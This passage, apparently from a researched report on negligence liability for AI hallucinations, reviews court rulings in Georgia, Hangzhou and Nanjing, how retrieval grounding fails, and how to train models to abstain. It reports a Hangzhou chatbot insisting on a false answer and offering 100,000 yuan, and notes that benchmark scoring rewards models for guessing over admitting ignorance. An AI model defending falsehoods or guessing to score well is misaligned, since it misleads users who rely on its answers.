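In the same post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman raises another difficulty. If industry practice sets the standard, a defendant that is the industry's biggest company more or less sets its own standard and will probably always meet it. Smaller companies without its resources may not meet it. He also expects expensive arguments over what the industry is, what its standards are, and whether a defendant should have adopted newer methods that work better than the usual ones.

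Leading the industry protects a defendant only to a point. *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a court may find a whole trade too slow to adopt precautions, and under the Georgia authority that OpenAI cited, the profession sets the standard only "to a substantial degree". If a competitor overtakes OpenAI by adopting a technique that works, the comparison that protected OpenAI in 2025 would start to count against it.

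The case is a weak precedent. One trial judge decided it, and other courts may find her decision persuasive but do not have to follow it. She would also have dismissed the claim even if OpenAI had been careless. A year later, a review on Inforrm, a media law blog, found the outcome hard to dispute on the facts. It expected the real test to come from claims in which people rely on a false answer or spread it widely. It also doubted that, as people come to trust AI more, courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight.

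### The Hangzhou ruling

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes in eastern China, had better evidence about precautions and gave a more detailed account of what a provider owes. A man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

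The court dismissed his claim in December 2025. It held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and nothing suggested that the company had used it to make such an offer. It also rejected strict product liability, so the man had to prove fault. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in a Chinese legal newspaper, lists the court's reasons: a chatbot has no specific purpose against which to inspect its quality, what it writes is not usually highly dangerous, the provider cannot adequately foresee or control each answer, and strict liability might hold back the industry.

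The claimant complained that he had missed a chance to apply and had to bear the cost of checking facts and pursuing his claim. The court held that these purely financial losses were not wrongful unless the company had breached a duty of care. The court set out that duty in three layers.

1. **Illegal content.** A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in 浙江法治报 that this is a duty to achieve a result, so a provider whose system generates such content is at fault.

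2. **Warnings.** A provider must tell users prominently that answers may be inaccurate. Where important interests are at stake, it must also give a direct warning at the time.

3. **Reliability.** A provider must use the technical measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate. The newspaper gives retrieval grounding as the example. Cheng calls this a duty to use suitable means, so a false answer does not by itself put the provider at fault.

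CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the third layer requires a system to be as reliable as the market average. The court expected more in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. But it thought the company could not technically review the accuracy of everything a general-purpose chatbot writes. White had made much the same claim in Georgia, and nobody opposed it.

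The company satisfied both layers that applied. It had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and had used retrieval grounding and other safeguards. The man also failed to prove harm or causation. He produced no evidence that he had missed an application, and the court concluded that the false answer had not materially affected his decision.

This is more specific than anything in *Walters*, because it connects a finding of reasonable care to a technique that other companies can adopt. But the chatbot had retrieval grounding and still got the campus wrong, then defended its mistake when the user corrected it. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, and the reports by lawyers and journalists do not make clear whether the system fetched any documents for that question, or whether they were the right ones. The duty is easy to meet if a company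 only needs to have the technique somewhere in the product, but much more demanding if it must also show that the technique works properly on the questions people ask.

Retrieval grounding was also only an example, and nothing in the reports suggests that every provider must use it or that using it is automatically enough. The court described the duty as adjustable because the technology is developing quickly. A measure that only the best companies use today may be the market average in two years, and a provider that has not changed its product would then fall below the standard.

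Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final between them. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, but the court had already announced on 29 December that it was in effect. Chinese courts do not have to follow a judgment of this kind, although Cheng expects this one to be a valuable reference. Liang advises AI companies to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings. That seems sensible, since the company won by showing what it had installed.

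### The Baidu case

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, did better against Baidu, the Chinese search company. In September 2024 he discovered that searches for his name brought up suggestions about a prison sentence and expulsion from the Communist Party. Baidu's AI answers then stated, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe, that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), a report in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), describes how he sent Baidu a formal letter and complained repeatedly through its hotline and a Beijing government one, but the false claim never disappeared completely.

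Li sued Baidu, asking for an apology posted on its home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost earnings, and compensation for distress. Baidu replied that hallucinations are unforeseeable accidents of a young technology, and that holding it liable would overburden companies developing new technology. The court still found Baidu at fault because the answer clearly identified Li, combined his photograph with false and degrading statements, and was bound to lower his reputation. But it awarded him no money, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken corrective steps afterwards.

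This is almost certainly the decision described in MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026), published on 12 June, two days after the Legal Daily report. The MLex article covers a ruling by the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court on AI-generated falsehoods that harmed one person's reputation. Li practises in Nanjing, and his case also ended after an appeal. Sina's 10 June notice, *【普法宣传】“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), also attributes a ruling about a crime invented by AI to an intermediate court in Nanjing. The Baidu case and the Nanjing appeal should therefore be counted as one loss for AI companies, not two.

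The unpredictability of false answers helped the company in Hangzhou but not Baidu, and two differences between the cases help reconcile the results. No provider can foresee every false answer, which is a good reason not to hold it liable for all of them, but it can foresee a particular one once someone has reported it. Chinese law also protects Li's reputation more strongly than the purely financial interest at issue in Hangzhou. The ignored complaints probably decided the case against Baidu, but this is an inference, because the reported reasoning concentrates on what the answer stated about Li and does not name a technique that Baidu should have used. The inference is fairly safe because MLex describes the Nanjing decision as stopping short of strict liability, which means the court must have found some failure.

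OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) records that the court ordered Baidu to apologise. It also mentions a separate copyright case, in which the court excused an AI search platform that had shown links to pirated television because the platform had acted promptly and had no intent to infringe. The entry is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of news reports, but it fits the idea that a provider's response to a known problem matters a great deal.

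In September 2026 Li reported that he had received a written apology, according to 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). His name also appeared to be blocked in Baidu's AI answers. If so, Baidu has stopped the falsehood by blocking all answers about him, which may not help a lawyer looking for clients.

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has since issued its own rules for AI disputes, as Beijing Review's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reported on 8 September. Because the court supervises all the others, its guidance carries more weight than either ruling, and a company would be unwise to treat Hangzhou's three layers as settled.

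### Cases that turned on other questions

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes *Walters* as a win on narrow grounds and expects harder cases, involving users who do not know that AI systems hallucinate, a company that ignored repeated warnings, or a falsehood that reached millions of people. The cases against Google are closer to these, but none of the rulings so far explains what care Google should have taken.

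In May 2026 a court in Munich granted an injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Google has appealed. Under German law a person can obtain an order against an unlawful statement without proving fault, but a claim for damages generally requires it. A company can therefore lose such a case with every known safeguard in place, so the injunction is not evidence that one was missing. A company must still obey an order to stop making a statement, even if no sensible competitor would have prevented the statement in advance.

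*Starbuck v. Google* is at an earlier stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI models generated false claims that he had committed sexual crimes and that the company did too little when he complained. A Delaware court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. At that point, a US court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. It does not hear experts or compare precautions, so the ruling doesn't show whether Google was careful. Starbuck can now seek internal documents, which could show what safeguards Google tested and why it rejected any of them. Even a verdict might not define ordinary care, because if the court treats Starbuck as a public figure, he will have to prove actual malice, as Walters had to.

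*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may be a better test. The plaintiff, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that it lost customers as a result, the kind of harm Walters admitted he had not suffered. If Wolf River is not a public figure, it would not need to prove actual malice to recover for those losses, so ordinary negligence could decide the case. To win on negligence, it would still have to show what safeguards a reasonable search company would have used that Google did not.

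### What the cases agree about

The courts in Georgia and Hangzhou both refused to treat a false answer as careless by itself, and MLex's account suggests that the Nanjing court took the same view. The Georgia and Hangzhou courts also agreed that a company running a general-purpose chatbot need not check every answer. Neither is reported to have considered a check limited to the most dangerous answers, so their rulings appear to leave open whether reasonable care requires one. The type of product also matters. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal was much less forgiving of an airline whose chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's fares.

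Both courts gave the companies credit for warning users and measured care against industry practice. The Hangzhou court required companies to match the market average, while the Georgia judge accepted the care taken by an industry leader and didn't need to decide whether an average company would meet the standard. Under either approach, a plaintiff needs evidence about other companies' products to prove negligence.

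Complaints from the person affected seem to matter everywhere. OpenAI stressed that Walters had never reported the error, and Baidu lost after Li had repeatedly reported the error about him. A company that ignores a specific, well-founded complaint is therefore in a much worse position than one that failed to predict a new falsehood.

None of these courts is known to have compared how often a product hallucinated with and without a particular technique. OpenAI won with an expert's description of its efforts, and the company in Hangzhou won by showing that it had installed common measures.

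## Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval grounding prevents a large share of wrong answers about recent events, and it was one of the measures that helped the company in Hangzhou win. For several kinds of product, a company that leaves it out now looks careless. But it can fail at every step, and a model given documents that don't contain the answer sometimes guesses more than a model given no documents.

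### How retrieval works and where it goes wrong

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the company's documents into passages and stores them in an *index*. It usually also converts each passage into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. If a document is missing from the index, the user gets either no answer or one from the model's memory. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Ask Practical Law AI, a research tool for lawyers that searched articles by the publisher's own lawyers but not court decisions or statutes. It gave incomplete answers to 62% of their questions. Outdated documents also cause errors. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes an answer in which Microsoft's Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 to report that a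 bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

When a question arrives, the program converts it into numbers in the same way and searches for the closest passages. Passages with similar wording can differ in meaning. Lexis+ AI, another legal tool, answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, using a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept. Magesh and colleagues also asked the tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered a real opinion by another judge, in a case whose plaintiff was named William Luther. They think the shared name probably caused the match. Similar names can also lead the program to fetch a page about one real person and the model to attribute its contents to another.

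The program next ranks what it has found and selects a few passages. A passage may be on the right subject and still be false, satirical or out of date. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Google's Gemini used a Radio France comedy segment as a news source. Lexis+ AI described a rule from a California case as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it.

The program then puts the selected passages and the user's question into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Longer prompts cost more, so the program often inserts only excerpts. This can cut out an exception or a date, leaving the user with a general rule stated confidently. The error is hard to diagnose from outside. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax courts, Magesh and colleagues could not tell whether the excerpt had lacked the key information or the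 model had ignored it.

After retrieving documents, the model writes an answer with citations, and it can misreport even a good source. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised players' rights in the things they created in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a real case on the right topic, and would have had to read it closely to notice the error.

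### What search adds

The most useful recent evidence compares the same models with and without search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each question came from that day's BBC reporting in one of six languages and had five possible answers. The models in the comparison chose correctly 89–97% of the time with search on and 51–61% of the time with it off. Without search, they could only judge which option sounded plausible, because their training had ended before the events happened.

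The test conditions favoured the models, because BBC stories are easy to find online and a list of options helps a model that is unsure. When the researchers repeated the test on a later day, accuracy was 87% with the options and about 70% without them. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, against 89–91% in the other languages, mostly because the systems found English pages on the same topic instead of the Hindi article. When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%. One model accepted the false detail 64% of the time, the highest rate for any model. Real users often misremember details, so a company that tests its product only on questions without errors will overestimate its accuracy.

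Suzgun and colleagues also used three AI models to sort 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of them the system found nothing useful, and in another 33% it found a source on the right topic with different details. It misread the correct source in only 3%, and attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place in 4.5%. These shares are approximate, because all three models agreed on only 55% of the errors. Some of the answers counted as errors may not be false. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put them at 10–12%, and the test counted the English figure as wrong.

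For news, then, a better index and better search would probably prevent more errors than a better model, but this is not true of every product. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues found in Lexis+ AI, and faulty reasoning to 28%. In Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%. The documents it retrieved often looked relevant, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

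Search also adds less where a model already has the facts. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave models search results while they looked for hallucinations in a text. Weaker models improved noticeably, but the strongest improved only slightly. This evidence is indirect, because spotting errors is a different task from answering questions. But it fits the news results, where every question was about something the models could not have learned in training.

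### Products that already had retrieval

A product with retrieval can fall far short of its advertising, as the legal tools did. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and other vendors made similar claims. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three tools with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so that they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%.

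GPT-4, working from memory, did worse than all three, but part of the legal tools' advantage came from answering less often. When the researchers excluded the questions a tool had failed to answer, the Westlaw tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for mistakes. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool was removing citations to overruled cases after the model had written its answer, which would have left the error in place without the citation that could have alerted the reader.

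These percentages are out of date, since the products have changed and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. The questions were also deliberately hard. But the problem persists. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) mentions a federal court that in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had copied propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

In the EBU study of consumer products, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45%. This often-quoted figure includes missing links and lack of context, which are not hallucinations. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and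 all four assistants were close to that rate. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

The judges were not neutral, since they worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, but anyone can check facts such as the date of a pope's death. The study tested finished products as the public used them, so it cannot show how many errors retrieval prevented. Its 20% figure is also not directly comparable with the single-digit error rates of 2026, because the assistants had to write out answers to broad questions, such as why the United States had bombed Yemen.

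More recent checks have had mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old figures as current or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online both before and after it published articles about them. Where a correction already existed, either the systems did not find it or the models did not follow it.

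### When the documents do not contain the answer

Ideally, a model's answer would indicate when the documents it received are inadequate. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how often this happens. They call a set of passages *sufficient* if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. For example, if the question is which laboratory gave error 404 its name, a page explaining that the error means "page not found" is relevant but not sufficient, because it does not mention a laboratory.

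Retrieval improved accuracy overall, but it also made the models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), which describes the same research, reports that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10% of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66% when it had insufficient ones. The documents may not account for the whole difference, because the questions for which retrieval fails may be harder than average. But models evidently still guess when given a relevant page, and the page may encourage them to.

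All of those models date from 2024. Newer ones still have the problem, though how often it occurs depends heavily on the test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models a fixed collection of documents and asked 150 questions about facts in it and 150 about facts that were not there. Six models for which it lists results invented answers to 2–18% of the questions about missing facts. In a harder test, Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings (rulings on a point of law) the court had cited a case for. In 1,670 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38–86% of those items.

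The models in Demir's test had to pick from a list with little time to reason, which probably raised the error rate. The similar wording probably mattered too, and this part of the test is realistic because search programs look for similar wording. A company therefore learns little from testing its product on questions unrelated to its documents. It should instead remove the document that contains the answer and leave in the ones that resemble it.

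Chatbots may have become less willing to decline questions about news for the same reason. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims in the news. They repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, more chatbots began searching the web, and the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. The extra answers would explain the whole increase only if more than half of them were false, so some of the increase may have come from unreliable pages the chatbots found. The 35% figure is out of date. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, while AI summaries above search results did worse.

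One remedy is to check whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question before showing an answer. A model that Joren and colleagues used for this check agreed with human experts on 93% of 115 examples. Refusing to answer whenever the documents were insufficient would be too strict, because leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, partly from memory. The researchers therefore combined the check with the model's own estimate of its confidence and withheld only the answers that looked worst on both. Among the answers the system gave, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%. Because this method doesn't involve retraining, a company can add it to a product built on somebody else's model.

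### What retrieval costs

Some of the cost recurs with every question. The model has to process the inserted passages, the search may carry a fee, and the user has to wait. Suppose, using invented prices, that a system inserts 6,000 tokens at $1 per million, pays $5 per thousand searches, and adds two seconds of waiting for users whose time is worth $18 an hour. The burden per question is then 0.6 cents for tokens, 0.5 cents for the search and 1 cent for the delay, or 2.1 cents in all.

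Search prevented 37 wrong answers in every 100, taking the middle of the ranges that Suzgun and colleagues report. At that rate, retrieval is worth its cost if the average wrong answer does at least about 6 cents of harm. This assumes the product would guess without retrieval, as the models had to in a multiple-choice test. If it would decline to answer instead, retrieval prevents little harm, and its benefit is that users get more answers.

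Longer excerpts are not always worth the added expense. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions that the documents were sufficient to answer, while raising it further to 10,000 had practically no effect.

Licences, by contrast, cost the same however many questions people ask. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's agreement with News Corp. The paper treats this as a deal for training data, so the figure is only a rough guide to the price of retrieval rights. Spread over OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, it comes to about 4 cents per user each year. A start-up with 100,000 users would pay $500 per user each year for the same deal. But a company may not need the most expensive source. Claude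 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in the news test and still answered 90% of the questions correctly, using other publications.

Somebody also has to maintain the index by adding new documents and removing superseded ones. The amount of work depends on how often the documents change. A shop that revises its returns policy twice a year has little to do, while a legal publisher has to record every decision that overrules another. Sadeddine and colleagues also warn that if people read AI answers instead of visiting the original sites, publishers may lose the income that pays for the documents.

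### Where leaving it out looks careless

Retrieval does well on most of the five questions for judging a technique. It works in commercial products as well as in the laboratory, at least for recent facts, and the cost per answer is small. It is also widely available. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all offered models with built-in search by February 2026, and a deployer can connect a model to its own documents without the developer's help. The main side effect is that models decline to answer less often. The answer to the last question, whether the technique prevents the kind of harm that occurred, depends on the case. Retrieval can supply a fact that the model lacks, but it helps much less when the model confuses one person with another or misreads a person's story. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. The BBC article it cited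 made clear that the police had begun the new investigation while his appeal was still under way, and the BBC's reviewer called the error materially unfair to the police.

The case for requiring retrieval is strongest when a company's chatbot answers questions about the company's own policies, and a company has little excuse for letting it answer them without retrieval. The company wrote the documents, needs no licence for them and knows when they change. Customers also have good reason to believe what a business tells them about its own prices and refunds, which is part of why the Canadian tribunal was so hard on Air Canada. Retrieval also suits the task, since the six models in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* found facts that were in their documents 90–97% of the time.

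The case for requiring retrieval is nearly as clear for questions about current events, although a company whose chatbot lacks search can instead take the reasonable precaution of having it tell users that it cannot discuss this week's news. If the chatbot answers anyway, it is guessing about events that were not in its training data, and the company can no longer excuse the lack of search by arguing that the technology is experimental.

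The leading legal research publishers adopted retrieval years ago, so a product for lawyers without it would fall below industry custom. Omitting it would also be unwise, because courts sometimes overrule their decisions, and a model's training data may contain far more text about the old rule than the new one. But legal research is also the field where simply having retrieval is the weakest evidence of reasonable care, as the 2024 test showed.

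For medical products, the argument rests more on how severe the harm can be. Drug and treatment guidance changes after a model's training ends, and a patient may act on a wrong dose before anyone can correct it. The Hangzhou court also expected more of providers in healthcare. A sensible company would use selected medical sources instead of the open web and check how well the answers match them. Suzgun and colleagues cite earlier research in which 30–50% of the statements in AI-written medical answers may have lacked adequate support from their sources.

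A company can reasonably leave retrieval out of a tool that writes fiction, because its users want invention. It can also leave live search out of a model that runs without an internet connection, such as on a phone in a remote area or inside a closed hospital network. But an offline assistant for mechanics can still search a stored copy of the repair manual, and leaving the manual out would be hard to defend. A company may also fairly skip searching for general knowledge that rarely changes, such as the boiling point of water, because a strong model gains so little from it.

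### Whether the label is enough

A court might credit a company for having retrieval without asking whether it worked. The reports of the Hangzhou ruling do not rule this out, and a judge without technical training may find it easier to confirm that a feature exists than to assess its quality. Companies would then have a reason to install the cheapest version and do nothing more.

Under negligence law, a search function that rarely finds the right document deserves no more credit than the broken radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. A court also cannot rely on citations as a sign of accuracy. In the news test, GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and was correct in 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 85% and was correct in 94%. Summarising search results did not prevent the injunction in Munich over Google's AI Overviews.

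A company that wants credit for retrieval should therefore be able to produce the following records.

- Error rates with retrieval on and off, for questions that its own users ask and in the languages they use. Users should have to receive a written answer in the test, as they do in the product, because multiple choice flatters the system. A score from a test without outside tools, such as the 2,104-question one in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), measures what a model remembers and reveals nothing about its retrieval.
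- Separate figures for how often the system found the right document and how often the answer was faithful to it. These show which part needs repair.
- Results for questions with a false premise, and for questions whose answer the testers have removed from the index.
- The dates on which staff updated the index, with a list of what they added and withdrew.
- The passages that the model received for each answer, kept for as long as a complaint is likely.

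Testing of this kind takes little work for short factual answers. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models grade 850 written answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them. Legal answers take more work to test. Magesh and colleagues had to read each one by hand, and even then a second expert agreed with the first on only 85% of a sample.

The stored passages may matter most in a lawsuit, where they can show whether the model received the right document. If it did, a plaintiff who blames poor search has identified the wrong failure. If the document was missing, the company will have to explain why nobody had added it.

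## Training and tuning models to say they do not know

When a model has not learned an answer and no document supplies it, the best reply is "I don't know". Leading models differ widely in how often they give that reply. On one test of factual knowledge in late 2026, of the questions they failed to get right, some models gave a wrong answer to 4% and others to 59%. A gap this wide suggests that how often a model guesses depends partly on what its developers choose to reward, and courts can judge that choice under negligence law.

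### Why models guess

Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard tests with known answers. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might earn the point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers out of ten, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

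Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others. On average, a model that always guesses gets 70 right, while one that says when it does not know gets 60. The first model ranks higher, even though it gives 30 false answers on average and the second gives none. A developer that tunes its models to rank higher on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

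Models from the same company can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time, while its o4-mini did so 1% of the time. Kalai and colleagues use this comparison in a summary they wrote for OpenAI, where three of the four worked. They don't think adding more hallucination tests will solve the problem, because a developer whose model abstains will still score lower on all the other benchmarks. They want the main benchmarks to change how they score answers.

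### A penalty for wrong answers

Under their proposal, each question states how sure the model must be before it answers. Call this threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

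With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3). At 60% it loses 0.6 on average, and at 75% it breaks even. In the invented test above, the guesser would lose 90 points for its 30 wrong answers and score −20, while the other model would still score 60. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

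The same reasoning works with monetary values. If a right answer is worth V and a wrong one does harm L, answering is worthwhile when p exceeds L/(L + V). With the figures invented earlier for the Hand formula, $2 for a correct answer and $500 for a damaging falsehood, the model should be 99.6% sure before it answers. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, 50% is enough.

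Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but think this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and its users. A company that sells only a medical or legal product has less of an excuse, since it knows what its users ask and roughly how much a mistake could harm them.

A threshold helps only if the model can estimate its chances of being right. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues propose testing this through behaviour, by setting several thresholds and comparing how often the model is right and wrong at each. They acknowledge that the scheme has only three categories, so it treats a misspelt name and a false accusation as equal errors.

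Some scoring now rewards models for avoiding wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, weights factual accuracy at 10% of its main index and avoiding wrong guesses at 5%. Under those weights, the guesser in the invented test would gain one index point for its extra right answers and lose five for its wrong ones.

### Ways to train abstention

The simplest method is to find which questions a model gets wrong and train it to respond to them by saying that it is unsure or does not know. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a version called R-Tuning. The developer tests the model on a set of questions, then trains it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" to those it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*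 (2026) uses medical exam questions and replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had failed, then continues with reinforcement learning. Each training run took about 24 hours. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a measured error rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

R-Tuning may have a weakness, because it also trains the model on answers the model did not know. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first and later increased them.

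An experiment by Demir shows why a developer has to measure both kinds of error. He trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 questions about court rulings, some of which had no correct option except "none of these". Training reduced how often the model wrongly chose "none" on questions that did have an answer from 58% to 7%, and raised its overall accuracy from 44% to 75%. But when no listed ruling was correct, the model picked one 38% of the time, up from 22%. The training took about 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card.

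Reinforcement learning can instead score abstaining below a right answer but above a wrong one. TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, because an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1. This scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' formula with t = 0.5, a threshold that is probably too low for medical advice.

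This scoring can also make a model abstain too often. The usual algorithm has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. On a hard question early in training, every attempt may be either wrong or an abstention, so the algorithm reinforces the abstentions. When *KARL* (2026) tested such rewards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, abstention rose rapidly at the expense of accuracy. Models trained this way often eventually abstain on every question. All the attempts then score the same, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce and learning stops. *TIAR* proposes a reward that varies with difficulty. Abstaining earns up to 1 point on questions the model always gets wrong and loses up to 1 point on those it always gets right.

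TruthRL's developers reported success, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that they used different data and settings, so another developer cannot assume the same gains. It also compares training with methods that take fewer resources, such as prompting the model differently or choosing which of its answers to release. Earlier results don't show which method would help a particular model most.

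Other methods reward an accurate statement of confidence. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), by Damani and colleagues, combines a reward for being right with a penalty called the *Brier score*, as *Abstention as an Action* (2026) explains. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 70% confidence loses 0.21 points on average, while one that exaggerates to 95% loses 0.27. The reward for being right must carry more weight than the Brier score. Otherwise a model could score higher by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero stated confidence than by giving its best answer.

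Demir also tested whether one model can learn calibration from another. He trained Qwen3-8B to copy the probabilities given by Jev, a commercial model designed to be well calibrated, without providing any correct answers. The average gap between Qwen3-8B's confidence and its accuracy fell from 50 percentage points to less than 3. But training on the correct answers calibrated it just as well and made it more accurate, so the main advantage of copying is that it doesn't require correct answers.

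A company can also set the level of caution when it uses the model. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model can stop partway through its reasoning, and the system then refuses or passes the question on. The developer sets the value of stopping, which controls how often the model stops. If a model outputs probabilities, a deployer can choose a threshold without retraining it. A hospital and a games company could then use the same model with different thresholds.

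### When the right legal authority is missing

In Demir's October 2026 study, the six text-generating models could answer "none of these" when the right ruling was missing, but they still chose a ruling in 38–86% of those cases. Most of the models were cheap, so these are not the error rates of the best legal products.

He also tested four *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the first of these, chose a ruling on only 30% of the questions where none was right, less often than any of the other decision models or the six text-generating models. But it abstained on 26% of the questions that had a correct answer, while every text-generating model abstained on less than 8%. A lawyer using Jev would have to look up about one in four answers that the tool could have found.

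Perplexity's pplx-decider, which has an adjustable threshold, did not beat the best text-generating model either. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 4% of the answerable questions and detected 62% of the cases where the right ruling was missing. With its threshold set to give the same 4%, pplx-decider detected 58%.

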